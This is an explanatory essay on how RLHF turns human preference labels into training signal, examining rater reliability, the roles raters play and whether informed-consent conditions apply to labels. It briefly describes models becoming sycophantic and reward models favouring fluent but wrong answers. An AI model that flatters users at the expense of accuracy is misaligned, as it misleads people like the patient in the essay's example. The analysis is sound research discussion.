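# What makes a human judgment valid evidence of preference for training AI

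## How human judgments become training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model to produce outputs that people's recorded judgments favor. Developers apply it mainly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, which gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully. Nobody knows how to write "helpful" or "tactful" as a formula a computer could optimize. But people can recognize a helpful answer, and they find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

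RLHF relies on treating each such judgment as a sign of what somebody prefers. Suppose a woman on the third day of a seven-day course of antibiotics writes to a chatbot. Her fever has gone, the tablets upset her stomach, and she would like to stop. Answer A warmly agrees that she can stop, since she feels better. Answer B tells her that feeling better does not mean the infection has gone, and that she should keep taking the tablets unless her doctor shortens the course. Suppose also that B is right about her infection, and that stopping now carries a real risk of relapse.

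### The steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that became standard. The OpenAI team hired about 40 raters, people whom a developer pays or recruits to judge outputs (also called annotators or labelers). The raters first wrote ideal answers, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts.

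A language model draws each word from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield many different answers. The team collected several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the raters then ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair enters the training data with a label that records which answer the rater ranked higher.

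The team used the labels to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. Engineers often build one by replacing the last layer of a language model with a layer that outputs this score, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training adjusts the network to score the answers people chose higher than the ones they passed over.

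In the last step, the language model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model takes the place of the raters, so no human needs to read these answers. Any mistake in how the labels represent the raters' preferences therefore carries over into the language model's behavior.

The method spread quickly because it worked well. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred the outputs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Developers seldom stop after one round of judgments. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic updated its models roughly every week with fresh judgments. *Deep Reinforcement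 Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a process in which engineers keep revising the labels, the prompts and the reward model.

### From choices to scores

The usual link between labels and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write rA and rB for the scores of two answers. Then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Equal scores give a 50% probability that A is preferred. If A's score is higher by 1.1, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(-1.1)), or about 75%. If it is higher by 2.2, the probability is about 90%.

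To fit the model, engineers work backward from the raters' choices to the scores that make those choices most probable. If three in four raters pick answer A in the antibiotics case, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 in A's favor. The prediction depends only on this gap, so adding 10 to both scores would not change it. The scores therefore show only that people tended to choose one answer over another, not that either answer is good.

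Training can greatly amplify a score gap of 1.1. The standard objective rewards high scores and subtracts a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, for drifting away from the starting model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the exact solution. The ideal trained model produces each answer with its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model was equally likely to write A and B, the gap of 1.1 makes A three times as likely as B when β is 1, nine times as likely when β is 0.5, and about 60,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. Actual training may not reach the ideal solution, but it can still turn a three-to-one split among raters into a model that almost always tells the patient to stop.

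As a description of a person judging, the formula is demanding. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind it:

- A single number captures everything the person cares about in an answer.
- Only the difference between the two numbers affects how likely the person is to choose one answer over the other.
- Preferences are transitive: someone who ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C.
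- Each comparison is independent of the others, and it makes no difference who does the judging.

Real raters violate these assumptions. Raheja and Pochhi point out that people's preferences can be circular when different qualities matter most in different comparisons. A rater might pick B over A because B is accurate, C over B because C is short, and A over C because A is kind.

The formula also implicitly assumes that the rater makes a full effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) makes this assumption explicit by adding a parameter for the rater's commitment. A value of 1 gives the standard formula, and a value of 0 means the rater labels at random. If the parameter multiplies the score gap, a half-committed rater picks A about 63% of the time when a fully committed one would pick it 75% of the time. An engineer who fits the standard formula to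 the careless labels will conclude that the raters see less difference between the answers than they do.

The same 75% can come from very different groups of raters. Every rater might lean mildly toward A, three quarters might be certain of A and the rest just as certain of B, or half might be certain of A while the other half click at random. If each rater sees the pair once, the expected labels are identical and the fitted gap is 1.1 in all three cases. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that choices between two answers cannot identify the different types of rater behind them, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

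This also applies to newer methods. Direct preference optimization, for example, trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model, but it still uses the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Kinds of judgment

Pairwise choice is the most common form. Bai and colleagues' raters chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. They could also mark how strong their preference was. The team threw out the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. So a rater who found B somewhat clearer and a rater who thought A could put someone in hospital would have left the same label. The label is also purely relative. Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often just the better of those on offer.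 If both answers had told the woman to stop, one of them would still have been labeled as preferred.

A numerical rating applies to a single answer. For instance, Ouyang and colleagues had raters score each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7. According to Lambert, developers mostly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information, though they can also convert ratings into comparisons by pairing the top-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

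Many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which record only one bit about a single answer, with no alternative shown. A method called Kahneman-Tversky optimization can train a model directly on these ratings, since it needs only some answers marked good and others marked bad.

Developers can also infer a judgment from what people do. The image generator Midjourney shows several pictures for each request, and Lambert reports that companies of this kind train on which picture the user selects. The user is choosing a picture to keep and may not think of the click as an evaluation. Similarly, a developer may read a user's "perfect, thanks" as approval, although it is ordinary politeness.

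These forms also differ in who does the judging. A user (someone who uses the model for their own purposes) knows what they wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters had not written most of the prompts they judged and might misread what the writer intended.

### Where people still judge in 2026

Much of the training signal now comes from sources other than human judgments. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the final answer or run the code, and the result serves as the reward. In other areas, a second AI model compares the responses, and it may follow principles written by the developer. This practice is known as AI feedback. Lambert says the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown.

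People are still involved, however. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that the later stages of training aim at the values in a written constitution, and that it uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says that preferences are needed where there is no right answer to check against, such as when judging which of two explanations is clearer or which of two tones is kinder.

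People now also help write the criteria used in later grading. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who found work through Mercor, a company that sells training data. On her first project, several hundred people made up questions that users might ask, wrote ideal answers, and listed in detail what made each answer ideal. Each task took hours. On her next project, she graded real users' conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well it followed instructions. AI companies pay professionals to write criteria because a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, unlike a program, has no objective test. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that rate for a civil rights attorney.

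This shift does not make the quality of human judgments less important. A list of criteria is a judgment that someone makes once and a grader applies many times. If the writer gives ten points for respecting the patient's wishes and two for mentioning the risk of relapse, answer A may win every time. AI feedback can also carry over the biases of the model doing the judging. If that model was itself trained with RLHF, some of those biases may have come from human raters.

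### Reliability and validity

Reliability is easier to measure than validity. A judgment is reliable if asking again produces the same answer, whether from the same person on another day or from another person comparing the same pair of outputs. It is valid if the answer shows what the developer takes it to show.

Most figures that developers publish about their labels concern reliability. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers on some 320 comparisons. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Low agreement is a warning, though it may also mean that people sincerely want different things, and everybody can misread the labels even when agreement is high. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example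 of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Her answers will be stable and sincere, but they will measure the wrong thing if the developer had emotional support in mind.

Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Raters who all like the look of a source will agree closely with each other, but their agreement isn't evidence that the source exists.

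The reward model reproduces such patterns. On data about helpfulness, Bai and colleagues' reward models predicted workers' choices at very nearly the rates that the Bradley-Terry formula implies. But in one test pair written by people, the models scored a fluent explanation of American presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know", even though the explanation contained errors, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538). Predicting workers' choices on ordinary pairs therefore doesn't show that a reward model captures what the workers wanted.

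Ghafouri and colleagues think that labels probably reflect stable preferences when one answer is plainly better than the other, but are less likely to when the criteria are vague or the question depends on values. The antibiotics case is hard to classify because one answer is plainly better, but only to someone who knows the medicine.

Suppose a paid rater compares A and B and picks A, while a user who received only A writes "perfect, thanks". A developer who records both judgments has two pieces of data in favor of telling patients to stop early. A model trained on enough such data may become more sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with people at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A workable way to test whether each judgment is valid evidence of the person's preference is to ask whether it would probably have been different had the preference been different.

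Suppose two raters know little about antibiotics. One wants patients to get accurate advice above all, and the other cares only about warmth. Both may well pick A, the first because she sees no error in it. Similarly, a user who would rather hear an unwelcome truth and one who only wants permission can both type the same two words of thanks, since neither can tell from A that it is mistaken. Each pair produces the same data despite having different preferences. Raters face a further complication, because a developer may want them to apply the company's standards, report a fact, or speak for people like themselves. What would have to be true of these people, and of how they were asked, for their answers to differ when their preferences do?

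## What a rater's judgment is evidence of

What a rater's judgment is evidence of depends on what the developer wanted from the rater. Suppose a rater picks answer A in the antibiotics case, and a researcher at the company would have picked B. The researcher might correct her, ask what she knows about antibiotics, or accept that her view counts even though he disagrees. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, traces these reactions to three roles that raters can play, and notes that developers rarely say which one they intend.

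### Three roles for raters

In the role Coyne calls extension, raters judge cases the designers have no time to judge, and answer as the designers would. The designers' view is the standard, so they can overrule a rater whenever they disagree with her.

When a rater's judgment serves as evidence, it gives the designers information they did not already have and would be irrational to ignore. That information may be about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or about what some community believes or prefers.

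In the less familiar authority role, a judgment gives the designers a reason to act because of who made it, even if they think it is wrong, much as a vote does. Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has this authority. A group might have it if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to let it decide. He calls such a group a "mini-legislature".

Each role calls for different people, questions and checks:

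| Role | Whom to select | A question that fits | How to check the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who tend to judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own answers |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this answer true? | See whether raters agree with one another |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither of the checks above |
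| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither of the checks above |

Agreement among raters is a useful check only when a question has one right answer. A developer should worry if doctors agree 63% of the time about antibiotics, but the same rate on a question of public opinion just shows that the public is divided. Coyne therefore recommends recording the share of raters on each side of such questions, not just the majority's choice.

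Some roles are incompatible. A developer can't select raters because they agree with the designers and then present them as representatives of the public. Coyne warns that a company could launder responsibility this way, blaming its raters when a model does harm even though it controlled their judgments. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get things right and because of how courts choose them.

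The antibiotics case involves more than one role. Whether stopping early risks a relapse is a question of fact, and Coyne assigns a similar question, about medication dosage, to the evidence role. How warmly to word the warning is a question of style, which he leaves mostly to the designers because the product is theirs. A single label for "the better answer" merges the two questions. Coyne would collect separate judgments on each, from different raters if necessary. He admits that someone would still have to decide how to weigh them.

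### OpenAI's raters and Anthropic's

Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues trained at OpenAI. They wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and their hiring process fits that description. Candidates ranked outputs and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the results with their own answers, using 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. The researchers also graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts, looking for an average score of about 6 out of 7. Once hired, raters could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room.

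In Anthropic's 2022 project, by contrast, Bai and colleagues mostly let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. They spot-checked the workers' writing rather than filtering workers by agreement, because they expected people who wrote well and held interesting conversations to judge well too. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Coyne reads this as the evidence role, with the workers as independent judges of what is helpful.

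The two projects do differ, but neither fits its side of the contrast exactly. Ouyang and colleagues listed four influences, with the raters' own preferences first and the researchers' preferences and the customers who wrote the prompts among the others. Raters were told to infer what each prompt's writer intended, so their labels are evidence about a third person. Coyne does allow for a nested case like this one, in which the designers prefer that raters track something else.

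It isn't clear that screening raters for agreement made them more uniform. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test, and its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. This comparison is only suggestive, because the study wasn't testing the effect of screening.

When the team at Anthropic first reviewed its workers, about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data, so the crowd was small. Condorcet's jury theorem, the usual argument for the wisdom of crowds, also assumes that each judge is right more often than wrong and that judges err independently. If each rater has only a 25% chance of picking B, the correct answer in the antibiotics case, a majority of nine independent raters will pick it about 5% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that chance further.

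Instructions can change a label even when the rater's opinion stays the same. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A conscientious rater who found response A more helpful to a patient who wants to stop, and response B more truthful, should have chosen A in training and B in evaluation. Coyne complains that instructions like these leave raters unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. Ouyang and colleagues did define each word at some length in the evaluation guidelines, but for borderline cases they told raters to ask which output they would rather receive themselves, so those labels again depend on the rater's own preference.

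### What a label might be evidence about

Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) is the standard discussion of what an AI system should follow, and its candidates include a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out that "preference" alone can mean a disposition to choose something, a feeling of liking it, or a judgment that it is better all things considered. A developer could therefore treat a rater's choice of one response over another as evidence of at least five different things.

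How strongly a rater's choice indicates that an answer is true depends on what the rater knows. An ordinary rater's choice of answer A is almost no evidence about whether it is safe to stop the tablets, because she would have made the same choice either way. A pharmacist's choice would be much stronger evidence.

A rater's judgment can also be evidence of the community's view of what a chatbot ought to tell a patient. The rater needs no medical knowledge for this, but one person is a very small sample. Even a representative sample would show only what people think. If most people mistakenly believe that feeling better means being cured, most of the sample will too.

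The label is strongest as evidence of momentary liking, since the rater read two answers and picked the one that pleased her more. But this is the target that matters least to the patient, who will be living with the consequences next week. *RLHS* (2025) compares models trained on immediate feedback with models trained on feedback given after a simulation of what happened next. Immediate feedback produced higher satisfaction at the time, but lower ratings in hindsight and less actual benefit. Language models rather than people supplied the training feedback, so the result shows how momentary liking and later benefit can differ, but not how often they do for human raters.

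A rater's preference is stable if she would express it again on another day or in response to a different wording. Ghafouri and colleagues add that it should predict her actual choices and fit with her related attitudes. They found that one person had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Each rating might record a passing reaction, but none predicts the next one well. The rater who picked A may have a stable preference for safe answers, but her choice doesn't reveal it because she saw no risk.

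Finally, there is what she would endorse if she knew the relevant facts and had thought about them. If she were told that stopping now could bring the infection back, she might switch to B at once. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this an informed preference, and consider it a partial answer to the problem that people change their minds as they learn. Nobody can observe an informed preference directly, so somebody has to decide which facts the rater should have and how much thinking is enough. The concept also doesn't help when people's values change for reasons other than learning, as they may under the influence of an addictive product.

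The same click can therefore be strong evidence of momentary liking without being evidence of what the rater would endorse. Developers who call their labels "human preferences" usually hope to measure one of the last two targets, but the labels they collect are closest to measuring momentary liking.

### How much a label shows

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under two competing hypotheses. For a label that favors A, the ratio is:

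P(label A | prefers A) / P(label A | prefers B)

The ratio quantifies the earlier test of validity. It divides the probability that someone who prefers A produces the label by the probability that someone who prefers B produces the same label.

Suppose 80% of people who prefer A label A as better, and so do 30% of people who prefer B, perhaps because they are tired or misread something. People who prefer A are then about 2.7 times as likely (0.8/0.3) to give that label as people who prefer B. In a group with 100 people of each kind, 80 of the 110 labels for A, or 73%, come from people who prefer A. Before seeing a person's label, a developer could only have put the chance that they prefer A at 50%.

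The probability that a rater who chose A actually prefers A also depends on how many raters prefer A overall. If only 20% do, the same label raises the probability from 20% to 40%, so the rater still more likely prefers B.

Suppose that answer A opens with a friendly line about the patient feeling better, and that every rater picks whichever answer sounds friendlier. People who prefer A on the whole choose it 100% of the time, and so do people who prefer B. The ratio is 1, so the developer learns nothing about their preferences. Random clicking also gives a ratio of 1, since both groups choose A half the time, but it does less damage because it pulls the two answers' scores together. When all the raters follow the same cue, they agree perfectly, and the reward model learns to score friendlier answers higher.

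Most real cues have a partial effect. Say that half of all judgments follow the friendly opening and the other half behave as in the 80% and 30% example. People who prefer A now choose it 90% of the time, and people who prefer B choose A 65% of the time, so the ratio for an A label falls to about 1.4. A label for B goes against the cue and remains equally strong evidence. Its ratio, P(label B | prefers B) / P(label B | prefers A), is 0.35/0.10, or 3.5, the same as without the cue (0.70/0.20). The cue makes B labels rarer, but a developer who knows about it has reason to take them seriously.

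Shared cues also undermine the usual remedy of hiring more raters. If several pharmacists independently judge the same fact, each with a ratio of 2.7, their ratios multiply, so three matching labels give about 19. But if all three labels result from the same friendly opening, they provide no more evidence than one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can shift many raters' labels in the same direction and make their errors correlated, so that a large dataset contains fewer independent judgments than it appears to.

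A ratio can fall below 1. In one of Anthropic's tasks, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and then chose the more harmful of two replies. A worker who forgot which task she was doing would have chosen the reply she thought better, and her label would have recorded it as the more harmful one. That label would still be informative to anyone who knew to reverse it. A label is useless when its ratio is 1, so a validity condition is whatever keeps the ratio away from 1. Medical ethics has a list of conditions under which a patient's "yes" counts, although there the "yes" serves as permission. Behavioral economists have a different worry, that people may form a preference only while answering.

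Whether a condition holds can depend on what the judgment is meant to be evidence of. Imagine a rater who fears losing her job if she disagrees with the researchers, and who has become good at guessing what they want. Her labels are excellent evidence of the researchers' preferences but weak evidence of her own, because she would have given the same answers whatever she preferred. A developer using raters for extension might be satisfied with her work, but one who wanted independent evidence should discard it.

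The ratio applies less directly to the authority role, since a vote counts even when the voter is wrong. But a label carries a representative's authority only if it depends on her view, and a representative who misread the question or clicked at random to finish sooner hasn't really decided anything.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object that this effort goes into measuring the wrong thing. They call the dominant approach "preferentist" because it assumes that preferences adequately represent human values and that a system is well aligned if it satisfies those preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats this criticism and adds that current training methods treat preferences, and the unexamined values behind them, as uniform and unchanging.

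The central argument is that people prefer things for reasons, and a label leaves those reasons out. One rater might choose B because patients deserve the truth, and another because patients should do what doctors say. They agree about the antibiotics but will disagree when a doctor is wrong. Their labels don't determine which principle a reward model trained on them should apply to the new case. Li (2026) makes a related point about healthcare in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. Nurses may focus on holistic care and advocacy for the patient, and physicians on accurate diagnosis and treatment, and pooling their judgments can hide this difference.

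Sometimes a rater has no preference between two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure one without political freedom. She may prefer neither country without considering them equally good. If she has to choose one on a form, she will still produce a label, and the likelihood ratio will compare two false hypotheses.

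Even when raters have preferences, those preferences can be bad guides. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) summarizes the standard complaints, including that people want things that harm them and adapt their wants to poor circumstances. For example, a patient used to dismissive doctors may be content with a careless answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their majority view will almost certainly cause harm.

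Their alternative is to align an AI system with standards appropriate to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant, for example, respects a person's autonomy, helps her make an informed choice, and doesn't pretend to know what is best for her when the choice is hard. By that standard, the chatbot should tell the patient about the risk of relapse, no matter how many raters enjoyed reading answer A.

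This is a strong case against treating preferences as the final goal but a weaker one against collecting them, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept. They observe that raters in RLHF mostly judge whether an output meets the standard for its kind, for instance by following instructions or avoiding harm, and seldom report what they want as users. On this view, a machine can learn an approximation of that standard from the labels. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) likewise argues that a reward function can encode any of Gabriel's targets, depending on how developers learn it, though it may not be the best way to represent norms.

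The standard itself will also come from people's judgments. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) shows both the appeal and the limits of asking raters for more than a label. In one of its examples, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In the shorter reply, the assistant says it doesn't speak that language and asks for English. In the longer one, it says it doesn't understand the two odd words and asks for more context. The rater preferred the longer reply and wrote that the shorter one seemed a little snarky and dismissive. A developer with only the label could easily have guessed that she liked the detail and trained the model to be wordy.

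Bell and colleagues use a language model to turn such explanations into general principles, group similar ones, and keep those that best predict people's choices. They add principles from a survey in which people, before talking with a model, described how AI should behave. Concerns about safety and fairness appeared much more often in the survey than in the explanations, presumably because ordinary conversations rarely raise them. This is a gain over labels alone, but the evidence that the resulting principles are better comes mainly from participants who said they preferred them to principles derived from labels without explanations. On standard benchmarks, models trained on the two sets performed about equally well.

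Explanations and statements of value can be tested the same way as labels, by asking whether the rater would have written something different if she had held different values. People sometimes choose first and find a justification afterward, and a rater who doesn't know about relapse can't mention it in her reasons. She might sincerely write that a good assistant respects what patients want, and the developer would then have a principle that still favors answer A.

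## What informed consent requires and whether its conditions carry over

A patient's "yes" on a consent form may reflect a considered decision, but it may also reflect fear, confusion, or a doctor who left something out. The doctrine of informed consent separates these cases by requiring voluntariness, capacity and adequate information. There is a fairly simple argument for applying the same conditions to the human judgments used to train AI models.

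### From Nuremberg to *Canterbury*

For much of history, doctors did not think patients needed to know much. Nir Eyal's *Informed Consent* (2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes ancient Greek advice to physicians to "conceal most things from the patient".

The modern rules began as a response to Nazi experiments on concentration camp prisoners. The first principle of *The Nuremberg Code* (1947) calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and already includes all three conditions. The subject must have the legal capacity to consent, be free to choose without force, fraud, deceit or duress, and understand enough to make an informed decision. Everyone who runs the experiment is personally responsible for checking the quality of the consent.

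*The Belmont Report* (1979), by a US national commission, divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It defines coercion as threatening people with harm to make them comply, and undue influence as offering them an excessive or improper reward. It also warns that a rushed or disorganized explanation can prevent an informed choice even if it leaves nothing out.

Both documents deal with research. For ordinary treatment, the landmark case is a lawsuit by Jerry Canterbury. He was a 19-year-old FBI typist with back pain when a surgeon, William Spence, operated on his spine in 1959. Spence had told Canterbury's mother that the operation was no more serious than any other. The next day, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralyzed from the waist down. Spence later testified that about 1% of these operations lead to paralysis. He had not mentioned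 the risk because he thought it might scare patients away from surgery they needed.

In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit described true consent as "the informed exercise of a choice". It held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, regardless of what other doctors usually disclose. This standard lasted, although the ruling only entitled Canterbury to a new trial and his surgeon ultimately won, as Valley News reported in Canterbury's obituary.

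To win damages, a patient also had to show that disclosure would have led to a different decision. The court supposed that he had known more but had the same wishes. The test for valid evidence is similar, except that it changes the rater's preferences and keeps her knowledge fixed. A rater's choice of A can fail both tests if she doesn't know about the risk of relapse.

The court asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, rather than rely on the patient's own account of what he would have done, which would be a guess made after the injury. A developer who asks raters afterward whether they would have chosen differently will probably face a similar problem.

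### Two meanings of consent

In their chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) argue that people use "informed consent" in two senses. The first is autonomous authorization, in which a person understands what is proposed, is not under someone else's control, and intentionally gives permission. The second is consent that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a hospital's requirement for a signature and a witness.

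A patient can autonomously authorize an operation without satisfying the rules for valid consent. In an example from Faden and Beauchamp, 19-year-old Carol decides to give a kidney to her injured twin. She is well informed, has thought about donating for years, and discusses it at length with the transplant team. But the legal age for consenting to surgery in her state is 21, so her parents can sue the hospital for operating without valid consent. The rules can also be satisfied without autonomous authorization. Under a North Carolina statute they cite, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the explanation, even if the actual patient hadn't.

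Doctors have often overlooked the first meaning. *Informed Consent* (1995), an encyclopedia entry by the same two authors, describes a 1982 survey in which only 26% of American physicians connected the term with a patient's giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most seemed to think it meant explaining things to patients.

Labeling projects can make the same mistake. A rater who passes a qualifying quiz, waits the required minute on each pair, and ticks a box confirming that she read both answers has satisfied every rule, even if she spent the minute looking at her phone. The same project might reject a pharmacist's label because she took only ten seconds to spot the problem with answer A. Like Carol, the pharmacist made a real decision that didn't satisfy the rules.

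### Why all three conditions are needed

A judgment is voluntary when the person makes it free from coercion, undue pressure and manipulation. Capacity is the ability to understand, appreciate and reason about the particular matter, and to express a choice. Faden and Beauchamp stress that capacity varies with the task and over time: a patient may be able to decide about a simple procedure but not a complicated one, or may lose the ability during a manic episode and regain it later. A person has adequate information when they have and understand the facts that would matter to the judgment.

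Fully meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing another. As *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* points out, a competent person who acts voluntarily must still understand what she is authorizing. The same is true of raters. A pharmacist whom nobody is pressuring can't use her training if the screen doesn't show that the tablets are antibiotics. A rater can't use the relevant facts if they are all in a language she barely reads. And a pharmacist who has read and understood everything may still choose the response she expects most raters to choose if her supervisor docks the pay of anyone who disagrees with the majority. In each case two of the three conditions hold, but the rater could easily have given the same label if she had the opposite preference.

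### The argument for borrowing the conditions

The argument runs as follows:

1. The conditions exclude choices that do not express the chooser's own will.
2. A judgment that does not express the person's own view is weak evidence of what the person prefers.
3. So a judgment that fails one of the conditions is weaker evidence.

Premise 1 is close to Faden and Beauchamp's account of why the conditions exist, but there are competing accounts. Eyal discusses several proposed purposes, including protecting patients' health, preventing abuse, maintaining trust in doctors and respecting autonomy, and finds problems with all of them. What consent requires depends on its purpose. If disclosure exists to prevent fraud, an honest doctor who explains everything has arguably done enough, even if the patient misunderstood.

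Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, note that studies have often found poor understanding among participants in clinical research. On the standard view, these people did not give valid consent. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer thought this was too strict, according to PRIM&R's *Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*, a tribute to Wertheimer. They imagined a trial that randomly assigns people to one of two standard treatments for depression, with similar risks and benefits. The researchers explain this clearly, but some volunteers still believe that a doctor will pick the best treatment for them. Miller and Wertheimer argued that turning these volunteers away would be disrespectful and unfair, though they would insist on better understanding if some participants were going to get a placebo.

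This seems a good argument about whom researchers may enroll, but it leaves premise 1 mostly intact. Miller and Wertheimer agreed that the confused volunteer's choice is less than fully autonomous, though they thought it was fair to accept it anyway. Fairness doesn't solve the developer's problem, because if a rater misreads excellent instructions, the label is misleading even though nobody has behaved badly. Developers should therefore borrow the account of an autonomous choice rather than the standard a hospital or court can reasonably enforce.

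Premise 2 is easy to accept when a judgment isn't voluntary. If a supervisor insists on A, raters pick A whether they prefer it or not. The premise is less straightforward when a rater lacks information, because if she misses an error in A, she is still expressing her own view. For uninformed judgments, the argument works only if the developer wants to know what she would prefer if she were informed, not just which answer she liked at the time.

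A judgment can meet all three conditions and still be poor evidence of preference. A free, capable and well-informed rater can click at random out of boredom. She may also have had no preference until the question prompted one, as behavioral economists worry.

### A judgment gives no permission

Consent changes what other people are allowed to do. Faden and Beauchamp describe authorizing an act as taking responsibility for it and giving someone else the authority to carry it out. Surgery without that authorization can be battery. A rater who picks response A over response B is reporting that A is better, and her report may be false. She isn't authorizing anyone to do anything, so conditions meant to protect people from unwanted surgery may not apply to her label.

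The best reply comes from Faden and Beauchamp's own definition. A person consents autonomously if she acts intentionally, with substantial understanding, and substantially free from others' control, and if she authorizes a professional to do something. They observe that every substantially autonomous act meets the first three conditions, and that authorization makes the act a consent. Without authorization, the definition still describes when an act is a person's own, so a developer can apply it to reports as well as permissions. Capacity isn't on their list because they treat it mainly as a way to decide whom to ask, and developers can use it the same way to select raters.

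Alexander, Hurd and Westen, in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is an attitude, which a person can have without telling anyone. If so, signatures and labels are even more alike, because a signature is only evidence of consent, much as a label is evidence of preference. Dougherty replies that morally valid consent always requires public behavior. On his view the signature helps create the permission, so it is less like a label, but people must still understand what they are signing.

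In medicine, a refusal counts even when it is uninformed, but this feature of consent doesn't carry over to preference labels. Eyal describes a patient who refuses safe, beneficial surgery because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, when there is no time to correct him. Current practice still forbids doctors from strapping him down and operating, because they need permission to act but not to leave him alone. Labels have no such default, so an uninformed judgment against answer A is no better as evidence than an uninformed judgment for it.

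### A rater judges for other people

The court in *Canterbury* started from an adult's right to decide what happens to their own body. Defenders of informed consent often add, following John Stuart Mill, that people are usually the best judges of their own good and care about it most. Neither point applies to a rater, because the rater will not take the medication or suffer a relapse.

The conditions for informed consent matter even when a person has nothing at stake. A threat, a concussion or a blocked view would make a witness's testimony about a car accident less reliable, even though the accident happened to somebody else. Testimony is useful only if it depends on what the witness saw, just as a rater's label is useful only if it depends on what the rater thinks of the answers.

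Judging for others does change what a rater needs to know. The rater's role is comparable to that of a relative or friend who decides for a patient who can't. For research, the Belmont commission wanted this to be someone likely to understand the person's situation and act in their best interest. By the same reasoning, a rater in the antibiotics case should know something about the patient as well as the medicine, such as how badly the tablets upset her stomach and whether she can easily reach her doctor. The short message in that case covers neither.

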